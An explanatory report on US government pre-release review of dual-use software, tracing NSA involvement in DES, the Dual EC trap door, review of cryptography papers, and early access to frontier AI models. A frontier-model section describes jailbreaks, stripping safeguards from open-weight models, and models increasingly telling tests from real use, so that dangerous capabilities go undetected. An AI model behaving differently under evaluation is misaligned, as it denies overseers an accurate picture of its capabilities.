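# Government review of dual-use software before release, from cryptography to frontier AI

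## What pre-release review is, and the technical terms needed to follow it

Pre-release review is a government's examination of software, research or an AI model before its maker publishes, exports or sells it. Governments ask for it when a product is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military or hostile uses. Encryption is the older example, because a cipher that protects a bank's transfers will protect a foreign army's orders equally well. Since the 1970s, the United States government has tried in several ways to inspect, shape or hold back encryption before it reached the public. Since 2023, it has also sought early access to the most capable AI models, which can find security holes for programmers who want to fix them or for intruders.

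### Four forms of review

Review has taken four forms: licensing, voluntary submission, built-in government access, and government participation in the design. These forms give officials very different powers.

Under a licence rule, the maker needs permission, and officials can refuse it or attach conditions. *Cryptology Goes Public* (Kahn, 1979) describes how the exporter of a cipher machine had to apply to the State Department, which consulted the Defense Department before deciding. Conditions can change a product's design even when the product isn't banned. In the mid-1990s, for example, American companies could generally export mass-market encryption software only if it used 40-bit keys, which were already easy to break.

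Under voluntary submission, the maker decides whether to submit work for review and may publish it regardless of the reviewer's advice. Since 1980, cryptographers have been able to send their papers before publication to the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects US government systems, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, applies the idea to AI by letting developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. However, Breaking Defense (2026) notes that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's own assessments.

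Built-in access means that a product is sold with a means for officials to get into it. The Clipper chip, which the White House announced in 1993, would have encrypted telephone calls while letting law enforcement recover the key from escrow, where third parties held it for that purpose. Governments can also get involved earlier, during design, when there may be no finished product to examine. The NSA recommended changes to an IBM cipher that in 1977 became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the official cipher for unclassified government data.

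Built-in access and design work go beyond "review" in the usual sense, since officials do more than examine the software. But as with a licence, the government acts before release, and the public may get a different product as a result. The forms also overlap in practice. In 1995, as the National Research Council recounts, officials drafted criteria under which software with escrowed keys would get faster export review and could use keys of up to 64 bits. The draft criteria thus used export licensing to encourage built-in access.

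### Encryption, keys and code

Encryption scrambles data with a mathematical procedure, called a cipher, so that only someone with the right key can recover it. The key is a number, written as a string of bits (ones and zeros). *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) compares encryption to a combination lock on a safe. A burglar who cannot hear or feel the mechanism has to try one combination after another until the door opens.

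A symmetric cipher uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt a message, so two people who have never met need a safe way to share the key first. Public-key cryptography, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman created in 1976, removes that difficulty. Each user has two mathematically related keys and publishes one of them. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the holder of the private key can read it. The same idea makes digital signatures possible, because only the holder of the private key can sign and anyone can check the signature. Working systems generally use public-key methods to exchange a key and a faster symmetric cipher to encrypt the data.

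Most people use encryption through software, which exists in two forms. Source code is the text that programmers write and read, and a program called a compiler translates it into the machine instructions that a computer runs. Most users cannot tell how software works by running it. Source code does nothing until someone compiles it, but an author can print it in a book, and a reader abroad can type it in and compile a working program. Controlling only the compiled program therefore leaves a major way around the review, while controlling the source code too means restricting text that people read.

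### The arithmetic of key length

A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, and ten added bits multiply it by 1,024. An attacker with no better method tries them all, which cryptographers call brute force.

A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and a machine that makes a billion guesses a second can try them all in a little over 18 minutes. A 56-bit key has 2^16 (65,536) times as many possible values, so the same machine needs about 2.3 years. A 128-bit key would take about 10^22 years, several hundred billion times the age of the universe. On average, an attacker finds the key halfway through the search, which halves all these times and brings the 40-bit search down to about nine minutes.

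A billion guesses a second is a modest rate. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, ran a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000 and tested 92 billion keys a second. According to Microsoft's *Symmetric Key Length*, the machine found a 56-bit key in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the possible keys.

| Key length | Possible keys | Full search at 1 billion a second | Full search at 92 billion a second |
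|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 18 minutes | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 2.3 years | 9 days |
| 90 bits | 1.2 × 10^27 | 39 billion years | 430 million years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^22 years | 10^20 years |

The 90-bit row gives the minimum that Blaze and colleagues recommended in 1996 for data that had to stay secret for 20 years. They started from 75 bits, which they judged enough against the best-funded attackers of the day. They then assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, so an attacker can break keys one bit longer after each doubling, or about 14 bits longer after 20 years. Encrypting with a 128-bit key typically takes hardly more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit one, so companies that shipped the short key seldom did so to save money.

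All of this assumes that brute force is the best attack available. Key length sets only an upper limit on a cipher's strength, because a mathematical shortcut can make the cipher far weaker. Blaze and colleagues call it "rash" to assume that no shortcut exists, and note that nobody can be certain of this by inspecting a cipher. Every public-key system they knew of had shortcuts, so these systems needed keys at least ten times as long for the same protection.

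AI models have begun to find new weaknesses in cryptography. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. The attack does not affect systems in use. A more serious announcement came on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but the flaws had been there all along, and checking key lengths would not have revealed them.

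### One agency, two missions

The NSA was the reviewer in most of the encryption cases, either directly or as an adviser to the departments that issued the licences. The NSA's *About The National Security Agency* describes two main jobs. One is signals intelligence, which means collecting and reading the communications of foreign powers and terrorists. The other, which the agency now calls cybersecurity, is protecting US national security systems, including the codes that secure American weapons.

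These jobs conflict when the agency reviews a civilian product, because Americans and foreigners buy the same software. Kahn writes that when the NSA advised on DES, a small debate "seems to have broken out in secret" between its two halves. The codebreakers wanted a cipher weak enough to solve when foreign governments and companies used it, while the codemakers wanted anything they certified for Americans to be truly good. Kahn was reporting from outside and words his account cautiously, but the conflict follows from the agency's duties whether or not the debate took place.

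Key length seems to offer a way to make encryption strong against thieves but weak against the NSA. At the 1995 prices that Blaze and colleagues collected, breaking a 56-bit key would take, on average, 38 years for a hobbyist with a $400 circuit board and 12 seconds for an intelligence agency that had spent $300 million on custom chips.

Limiting keys to a length that an agency can break has two problems. Other governments can buy chips too, so their intelligence services can also break short keys. The agency's advantage over attackers with less money is also temporary. An agency with $300 million has 30,000 times the budget of a small business with $10,000, so it can break keys about 15 bits longer if both buy the same kind of chip. If the same money can break a key one bit longer every 18 months, the small business will have the agency's present power in about 22 years. DES was still widely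 used some 20 years after its design, so a cipher can stay in use for almost that long. A secret shortcut would avoid the problem of budgets, but only until somebody else discovered it.

The agency faces the same conflict when it finds a flaw by accident. It can tell the software's maker, who will fix it for everyone, or keep the flaw secret and use it. A model that is good at finding software flaws will make this choice far more common.

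### Frontier models, weights and safeguards

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, so a model that needed careful review one year may be ordinary the next. Its weights are the numbers learned in training that make up the model, and anyone who has them can run it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing.

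Developers release models in two main ways. In a hosted release, the weights stay on servers that the developer controls, and users send requests through an app or an interface for other programs. In an open-weight release, anyone may download the weights and run the model on their own machines. People often call these models "open source", usually wrongly, because most developers withhold the training data and code. A developer can also give a few testers or partners access first and widen access later, so "before release" can mean before anyone outside the company has access or only before the general public does.

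Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Developers build some safeguards into the weights by training the model to refuse. Others operate outside the model, such as filters that screen requests and answers, or checks on accounts that show signs of misuse. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Developers collect known jailbreaks and train models to resist them, and attackers then look for new ones. Bengio and colleagues describe one project that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. They report that attack success rates have been falling but remain fairly high. A reviewer therefore has to measure what the model can do and, separately, how reliably its safeguards prevent misuse.

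How well safeguards work after release depends on how the model is released. A developer that hosts its model can repair a weak filter for every user at once, close an account or withdraw the model. Someone who has downloaded the weights can leave the outside filters off, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls trivial, and can retrain the model until it stops refusing. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls open-weight releases "one-directional" because a company can release a closed model's weights later but can never take released weights back. Pre-release review is therefore close to the last chance to catch a problem in an open-weight model, while for a hosted model it is an early one.

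### The question behind the cases

When does early government access make the public safer, and at what cost?

Before the December announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are now moving their own systems to newer standards based on different mathematics and expect to finish by the first half of 2027. The early notice gave defenders time they would not have had if they had first learned of the weaknesses from an attack. Early knowledge of them would also be valuable to an agency that reads foreign messages. Because the companies are withholding their methods, outsiders cannot judge whether defenders or such an agency gained more.

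The benefit of holding back a release depends largely on what people can already get elsewhere. AI researchers use the term marginal risk for the amount by which a release raises danger beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. American export law has included a similar idea since 1969, when Congress recommended that licensing take account of whether a product was available abroad. If a rival product is on sale elsewhere and the American one is held back, its maker loses a customer and the restriction may protect nobody. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by only several months, so any safety gained by delaying a closed model may be short-lived. A review must also be able to detect the danger, and Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more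 often distinguish a test from real use, which could leave a dangerous capability undetected.

*Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a study of export controls on frontier AI, holds that the American encryption controls of the 1990s failed. According to the study, the usual lesson is that such controls struggle against software people can easily copy, and open-weight models present the same problem. This is plausible for licences on code that was already circulating. It applies much less to a hosted model, which its maker can still withhold, or to a cipher that officials helped to design, where the government was trying to influence the product and had no copies to stop.

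## How the NSA reviewed and changed two encryption standards

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) began as an attempt to give every federal office the same cipher for unclassified data. In May 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, asked the public for candidates. The replies showed how little cryptography existed outside the secret agencies. Smid and Branstad (1988) write in *The Data Encryption Standard* that the Bureau asked the NSA to evaluate any submissions and to supply a cipher itself if none arrived. IBM submitted one after a second call in August 1974. The NSA also gave Walter Tuchman, who led IBM's team, a security clearance and worked with him on the cipher, so it was judging a cipher it had helped to make. The Bureau published the cipher in March 1975 and, after nearly two years of argument, issued it unchanged as the standard in January 1977.

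### A short key and eight unexplained tables

DES encrypts 64 bits at a time, splitting them into halves and mixing them in 16 rounds. In each round it expands one half to 48 bits, combines those with 48 bits of the key, and passes the result, six bits at a time, through eight substitution tables called S-boxes. Each table returns four bits, and DES uses the resulting 32 bits to scramble the other half. Everything else in the cipher is linear, so without the tables an attacker could solve for the key with ordinary algebra.

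Critics objected to the 56-bit key and to the tables. In *Foreword to Cracking DES*, Diffie (1998) recalls hearing in 1974 that an IBM cipher was about to become a national standard. He reasoned that the NSA would not want a standard it couldn't read, but would get "a terrible black eye" if anyone caught it endorsing a weak one. A key that was hard but not impossible to search would solve both problems, and when the Bureau published the cipher, Diffie thought it had such a key. He first estimated that a machine to break DES in a week would cost $650 million, but he and Martin Hellman eventually arrived at $20 million for a machine that took a day.

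Martin Hellman wrote to the National Bureau of Standards in October 1975 that the proposed Data Encryption Standard was "probably secure against commercial assault" but might be extremely vulnerable to an intelligence agency. The machine he had in mind would use a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, to try every 56-bit key in about 20 hours. Making the key eight bits longer would have made the search take 256 times as long on the same machine.

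The Bureau held two workshops in 1976 to hear the critics. Participants in the hardware workshop estimated that a machine able to search every key in a day would cost $72 million and could not be built before 1990. At the mathematics workshop, Tuchman put the cost at about $200 million and doubted that anyone would build the machine (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security*, 1977). Even a tenfold difference in cost is equivalent to little more than three bits of key, so the gap between the estimates mattered less than how long people would go on using DES, which nobody could calculate.

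The argument about the tables was harder to settle. Tuchman said that IBM had chosen them to make the cipher stronger, and had learned while seeking export approval that it had "inadvertently utilized classified design principles". The NSA had asked IBM not to reveal the principles, or the attacks it had tried during 17 man-years of testing. John Scantlin, whose company was considering DES for large money transfers, complained that his staff knew how the cipher worked but not why. He worried that the tables hid a trap door, a deliberate weakness that only its maker could use. Diffie asked how a federal standard could be based on classified principles. Much the same question now applies to AI models, which the NSA director judges against a classified threshold.

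Outsiders could check much of the design because the Bureau had published the whole cipher. The 42 people at the workshop looked for a shortcut to breaking it and found only a symmetry that reduced the effective key length by at most one bit. One participant who had analysed the tables found no weakness, but thought their structure resembled one that could conceal a trap door. Inspection could establish little more than this. The workshop recommended adopting DES, and even Hellman conceded that it was probably the best standard available.

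The Bureau decided against a longer key partly because of the expected delay. One of its officials told the workshop that Motorola expected a 10 percent more complex chip to take about two years longer. Smid and Branstad, who both worked at the Bureau, later wrote that users and vendors agreed the key could have been longer at little extra cost, but thought 56 bits adequate for 10 to 15 years. Users and vendors also feared that any change would make DES products impossible to export, so the prospect of a government export review discouraged an improvement to the standard.

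### What the Senate found

Allegations of tampering led the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence to study the matter in late 1977. Its *Unclassified Summary* (1978) cleared the NSA of tampering with the design of DES "in any way". The committee found that IBM had made all the decisions, although the agency had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" and had indirectly assisted with the tables. The committee declined to settle the dispute about search times, but reported that most of the scientists it consulted thought DES more than adequate for at least five to ten years.

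The full study stayed classified, so the public could read the committee's conclusions but not the evidence for them, and the wording on the key was generous to the NSA. Much later, it emerged that the NSA had wanted a 48-bit key, IBM had started from 64 bits, and they had compromised on 56. The 1976 workshop had concluded that 48 bits was too short for most applications. In written answers archived by the PRIVACY Forum, an internet mailing list, the NSA later cited the committee's report when denying that it had ever tried to impose a weakness on DES. That denial is hard to reconcile with the bargaining over the key, unless "weakness" means only a hidden one.

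### Differential cryptanalysis and the hidden strength

The tables turned out to be better than the critics feared. In 1990 two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, began publishing a method called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker who traces one message through DES soon gets lost, because unknown key bits enter in every round. Biham and Shamir traced the difference between two messages instead. If *a* and *b* are the corresponding bits of the two messages and *k* is the key, then

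(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*,

where ⊕ compares two strings and writes a 1 wherever they differ. The key cancels out, so the attacker knows the difference entering a table without knowing the key.

The output difference is uncertain, but some differences are more likely than others. For a given input difference, a table has 32 possible input pairs and 16 possible output differences, so a perfectly even table would produce each output difference twice. In one real case, one output difference occurs eight times. The attacker links likely differences from round to round, has the target encrypt enormous numbers of chosen pairs, and looks for a pair that ends with the predicted difference. The attacker can then use that pair to learn information about the key.

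IBM's designers had known about differential cryptanalysis since 1974. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) published the rules they had used to choose the cipher's tables. One rule says that, for any given input difference, at most eight of the 32 possible input pairs may produce the same output difference. Others make a difference in one table spread to more tables in the neighbouring rounds. Under these rules, an attacker's best pattern survives two rounds with a probability of 35/8,192, or about 1 in 234. It has to survive six times in a row to cover 12 rounds, which happens about once in 1.6 × 10^14 tries. Biham and Shamir's attack needed about that many messages. The attacker would have to get the target's machine to encrypt more than a million gigabytes of chosen text, so trying every key remained easier.

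Coppersmith was one of the designers and admits to strong opinions, but anyone can check his account by testing the public tables against his rules. Hellman and colleagues had already worked out several of the rules from the tables in 1976. Outsiders can't tell from the tables how much the NSA contributed to them. Coppersmith recalls no rule that fully anticipated linear cryptanalysis, a later method that needs less text, although one of IBM's rules helped against it.

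He also explains that IBM and the NSA kept the design rules secret because they feared that publishing them would reveal differential cryptanalysis, which works against many ciphers, and that the United States would lose an advantage over other countries. Secrecy therefore protected the NSA's codebreaking, while DES users benefited from the agency's knowledge and users of other ciphers did not. In the late 1980s, for example, the Japanese telephone company NTT proposed a cipher called FEAL, and cryptographers broke early versions of it with the same family of techniques.

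### The machine that found the key

Later attacks on DES proved the critics right about the key. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) built its 1998 key-search machine to answer officials who said that breaking one DES message would take multimillion-dollar networks of computers months. The machine, an ordinary personal computer connected to a large array of custom chips, took less than a year to build. In January 1999, EFF worked with a worldwide network of volunteers' computers to find another DES key in nearly 23 hours (EFF, 1999).

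| Year | Estimate or machine | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Diffie's first estimate | $650 million | A week |
| 1975 | Hellman's estimate | $20 million | About a day |
| 1976 | Bureau workshop, for a machine in 1990 | $72 million | About a day |
| 1993 | Detailed design by Michael Wiener, a Canadian engineer | Under $1 million | Three hours |
| 1998 | EFF's working machine | Under $250,000 | 56 hours |

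Hellman told the workshop that the computer time needed for a calculation fell tenfold every five years. At that rate, his $20 million machine would have cost about $2,000 by 1995. Costs fell far more slowly, and DES served well for longer than its sponsors had planned. The mathematician Susan Landau judges that it remained strong until the mid-1990s.

DES stayed in use longer than expected. Richard George, who served on one of the NSA's evaluation teams, said in Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) that the agency wanted a cipher "as good as advertised" and did not plan for a longer key because nobody expected DES to last. The Bureau reviewed the standard every five years, and in 1987 the NSA proposed a replacement, but banks had invested heavily in DES equipment and asked to keep it. When EFF's machine ran, DES was still in 281 foreign and 466 American products. Diffie pointed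 out that messages already encrypted with DES, and perhaps already intercepted, were now exposed too.

### How Dual EC could hide a trap door

The second standard contained the kind of trap door that critics had wrongly suspected in DES. Encryption software needs random numbers to make keys, and if an eavesdropper can predict those numbers, even a long key gives no protection. In June 2006 NIST published a standard with four ways of generating random numbers. The NSA had proposed one of them, Dual EC, which was much slower than the others.

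Dual EC uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Adding a point *P* to itself *s* times gives the point *sP*. This is quick to calculate, but outsiders had no practical way to work out *s* from *P* and *sP*. The standard gives two points, *P* and *Q*, and the generator keeps a secret number, *s*. Each output is the horizontal coordinate of *sQ* without its first 16 bits. The horizontal coordinate of *sP* then becomes the next secret number.

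Now suppose that somebody knows a number *e* for which *P* = *eQ*. That person can predict the generator as follows:

1. Take one output and try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits. About half of them match points on the curve, and one of those points is *sQ*.
2. Multiply each candidate by *e*. For the right one, *e*(*sQ*) = *s*(*eQ*) = *sP*.
3. Take the horizontal coordinate of *sP*, which is the generator's next secret number.
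4. Calculate the next output and compare it with the real one to eliminate wrong guesses. Every later output then follows.

An outsider given only *P* and *Q* cannot feasibly find *e*. Whoever chose the points could have calculated *Q* from a secret number, and nobody could tell by looking at *Q*. An easy safeguard is to derive *Q* from a published starting value by a published procedure. One of NIST's authors asked in 2004 where *Q* had come from. According to emails that NIST later released, a contractor working on the standard replied that the NSA had rejected generating it openly, and that he could not discuss this in public.

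### From a warning to a working attack

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, presented the attack at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They showed that a trap door was possible but said they were not accusing NIST of planting one. Although anyone could repeat their algebra, no outsider could show that a person or agency held *e*. NIST kept Dual EC in the standard.

In September 2013, *The New York Times* reported that NSA memos leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness in Dual EC. NIST advised against using Dual EC within days, dropped it from a draft revision of the standard in April 2014 and issued the final revision without it in June 2015. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the security company RSA had received $10 million under a contract that made Dual EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied that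 it had meant to weaken its products. The NSA has never published *e*, the secret number needed to exploit the weakness, or admitted to having it. Its research director, Michael Wertheimer, wrote in 2015 that the agency's continued support for Dual EC after researchers warned of the weakness was regrettable.

An intruder can also take over a trap door. In December 2015 Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced that it had found unauthorised code in the software of its NetScreen firewalls. Stephen Checkoway and colleagues published an analysis of the software in 2016. Juniper had added Dual EC in 2008 with its own *Q*. The software was supposed to pass the output through a second generator, which would have blocked the attack, but a programming error skipped that step. In 2012 an intruder replaced Juniper's *Q* with another, and the change went unnoticed for three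 years. Anyone who knew the number corresponding to the new *Q* could decrypt private traffic passing through the firewalls.

The intruder did not need the NSA's secret. Whoever chose the constant *Q* could predict the output of the firewall's random number generator, so changing that constant was enough. Juniper's customers could not have discovered this from the published standard, because the decisive error was in code they did not have.

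### Who decides, NIST or the NSA?

Congress had tried to keep the NSA from controlling civilian standards. After a 1984 presidential directive extended the agency's role to unclassified government computing, the Computer Security Act of 1987 made the Bureau responsible for protecting unclassified federal systems and left national security systems to the NSA. The Bureau was to use the NSA's technical advice where appropriate.

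A memorandum that NIST and the NSA signed in 1989 blurred this division. It set up a working group with three members from each agency to review cryptographic matters before they became public, and it let either agency refer a dispute to the Secretaries of Commerce and Defense, and eventually to the President. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment argued in 1994 that the memorandum gave the NSA more authority than Congress had intended in the Act. NIST also had far fewer cryptographers than the NSA, so it often lacked the staff to judge the NSA's advice even where it had the legal right to reject it.

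NIST had already used a better process to replace DES. From 1997 to 2001, it ran an open competition in which entrants explained their designs and tried to break one another's. Two Belgians designed the winner, now called the Advanced Encryption Standard. Dual EC appeared five years later through the older, less open process.

After 2013, NIST asked outside experts to examine how it made standards. In 2014 they advised NIST to hire more cryptographers and make sure it could reject the NSA's advice when necessary. In 2016 NIST published procedures that commit it to developing standards openly and acknowledging the NSA's contributions, and it opened a public competition for ciphers that could resist quantum computers. NIST must still consult the NSA by law. If the NSA objects to a design for classified reasons, outsiders can learn that it objected but cannot test the reasons.

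## NSA review of cryptography papers before publication

The NSA influenced DES because the National Bureau of Standards had asked for its help. University researchers had not asked for it, and by 1977 they were publishing their own encryption methods. Over the next few years, an NSA employee warned them about arms-export law, the government put secrecy orders on two civilian encryption inventions, and the NSA objected to two research grants. In 1981 the agency settled for a voluntary system in which authors could send it their papers.

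### The 1977 letter

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, about several cryptography papers scheduled for an upcoming symposium. He warned that the IEEE and anyone who presented the papers might be breaking the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, which required a licence to export military ciphers. On his reading, a talk to an audience that included foreigners could count as an export. Meyer gave only his home address, but he turned out to work for the NSA. Wallerstein (1982) notes in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that the agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied any attempt to suppress scholarship. Inman cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

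Martin Hellman asked Stanford University's lawyers whether his group should go ahead with its talks. They thought the talks were legal and promised to defend him, but they advised his students Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig not to present their own papers, because the university might not be able to protect them the same way. At the symposium in October, Hellman presented the students' work while they stood beside him. The government took no action, and no paper was withheld because of the letter.

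### Secrecy orders on inventions

Patent law gave officials much firmer power. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office refers applications to the defence agencies. If an agency head believes that disclosing an invention "would be detrimental to the national security", the office must issue a secrecy order. The inventor then can't get a patent or disclose the invention until the agency lifts the order.

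In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied, through a foundation, for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, one of its computer scientists. Six months later, the Patent Office sent Davida a secrecy order warning that he could face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the device's principles to anyone except federal agents. The order gave no reasons, end date or way to appeal. Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle also received a secrecy order in 1978, for an inexpensive voice scrambler they planned to sell. Both cases caused a public outcry, and the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and Nicolai's in October.

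Publicity helped the inventors, who had little legal recourse. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, found that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate. The Patent Office could not challenge an agency's opinion, and the defence agencies had delegated the power to form such opinions to lower-ranking staff. Over 40 years, the armed services' patent board had requested more than 41,000 orders. Inventors had filed only 29 claims for compensation with the Defense Department since 1945.

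The Invention Secrecy Act also covered work that the ordinary classification system could not. A 1978 executive order barred officials from classifying private research that used no classified information unless the government acquired a proprietary interest in it, but the order did not change the Act. The Act applied only to people who sought patents, which left a large gap. The House Committee on Government Operations pointed out that private inventors could either publish an idea without owning it or apply for a patent and risk losing control of it. An academic who cared more about publication than royalties could publish without applying for a patent.

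### The dispute over research grants

Many academics needed grants, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, supported work on cryptography. In 1975 one of its grantees asked whether only the NSA had the legal authority to fund such work. The NSF's lawyers found no basis for that exclusive authority. After two NSA representatives visited in May 1977, an NSF officer agreed to send cryptography proposals to the agency for comment, but warned that the NSF would not accept an unexplained recommendation against funding.

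The arrangement came under strain in the summer of 1980, when Inman wrote to the NSF about proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, who had invented RSA, a widely used public-key system, with Adi Shamir. The NSA thought that publishing their likely results would seriously harm national security, and it suggested that both men contact the agency about funding instead. If they had accepted, the NSA could probably have classified their results.

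The NSF funded Adleman itself in December 1980, on the condition that he show it any results that might need classification before he published them, and then wait up to 60 days for a decision. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Rivest worked, objected to this condition as unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. The two sides negotiated new wording, and Rivest got his grant in September 1981.

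### The voluntary system of 1981

The NSA wanted to see papers before publication for several reasons. According to Wallerstein, the government feared that open research would give foreign states ciphers that the agency could not easily break, alert them to weaknesses in their own, or expose American codes. A published discovery could also shorten the life of equipment that would take years to replace. Some machines from soon after the Second World War were still in use, and the NSA was designing new ones to serve until 2030. But American businesses needed good encryption against fraud and sabotage, and too much secrecy in research could leave them without it.

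In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to look for a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group first considered requiring authors to submit every paper that fell under the NSA's definition of cryptography. It rejected this idea partly because it could not clearly assess the need for secrecy. The members had no security clearances for the work and had not asked for any.

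In 1981 the group proposed a voluntary system in which the NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when submitting them to a journal. The agency would choose which subjects to cover after consulting the technical societies. It would return papers promptly and, "to the extent feasible", explain any changes, cuts or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals would have to take part or follow the advice.

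Davida, a member of the group, wrote the only dissent. He opposed any restraint and doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He also feared that a voluntary system would be a first step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA would use the group's report to argue that controls were necessary.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under these procedures. It found national security problems in two, and Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with how they resolved both cases. The field had a few dozen researchers who published fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 was a large share.

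These figures support the view that the system worked as a truce. Researchers kept the right to publish, the NSA saw much of their work early, and the two disagreements ended in private settlements. Wallerstein cautioned that cryptography was an unusual field, with few researchers, few troublesome papers and a government agency that understood the subject well.

The NSA was not entirely satisfied with the system. It disliked the precedent and saw a danger in reviewing papers at the same time as the journals, whose referees would already have copies. It worried most that a "blockbuster" paper, reporting a radical breakthrough, would slip through. An author with such a paper had the most to lose by submitting it, and foreign researchers had little reason to take part. In 1990 Biham and Shamir, working in Israel, began publishing differential cryptanalysis, which IBM and the NSA had kept secret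 since 1974. The system therefore failed by the NSA's own standard. The low number of flagged papers doesn't show that it worked, because researchers with the most sensitive results may never have submitted them.

### Merkle's paper at Xerox

A dispute in 1989 showed how much an author's employer could affect whether a paper was published. Merkle, one of the students whose work Hellman had presented in 1977, now worked at Xerox and had written a paper on fast ciphers for software. Xerox sent the paper to the NSA, which asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox agreed. The 1981 proposal had offered authors an appeal, but that was of little use to an employee whose company had already accepted the NSA's request.

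A reviewer had passed a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer outside the company who later co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The NSA's request had persuaded a large company, but it did not stop Gilmore from posting the paper to an internet discussion group, apparently against Merkle's wishes, where readers around the world could copy it. Merkle presented the ciphers at a conference the following year.

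### The December 2026 disclosure

AI companies are now in a similar position to Xerox, having told the US government first about the weaknesses that their unreleased models found in today's cryptography. In their statement of 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the exact dates of the discoveries and the methods. The companies have also restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

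The public had learned of the discoveries three days earlier, when the NSA and two other US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed them. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Many people confused these findings with a paper Anthropic had published on 30 November about the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Outside experts could read that paper and judged it interesting but no threat to systems in use.

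In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin (2026) reported that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the undisclosed discovery "new" and "valid". Whitehouse said it concerned different algorithms from those in the Anthropic research and that they were currently in use, but he would not name them. His agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and he referred to the NSA any questions about who had made it and why the details were secret. His confirmation makes it very unlikely that the companies were exaggerating, but outsiders still have no details to test.

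NIST disclosed even less. In a short statement on 3 December, NIST (2026) expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to switch to them faster, but did not name the affected algorithms. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that this left the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, as the most useful source of technical information. As he understands it, the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy.

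Others tried to work out the secret from the official advice. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely respected cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms flagged in the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be a way to attack common 256-bit elliptic curves without a quantum computer. If he is right, the guidance revealed part of what the government was trying to hide. The lack of detail also fed much wilder speculation, including fears that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*).

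### Who decides, for how long, and who can check

| | Voluntary system of 1981 | AI findings of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who submits | Authors, when they submit to a journal | AI companies, before any publication |
| Who decides | The author, after hearing the NSA's advice | The companies, in consultation with the government |
| Appeal | A committee of five, with three members from outside the NSA's control | None announced |
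| Time limit | Prompt return of the paper | None announced |
| Who can check | Journal referees, then any reader | The companies, government agencies and those they brief |

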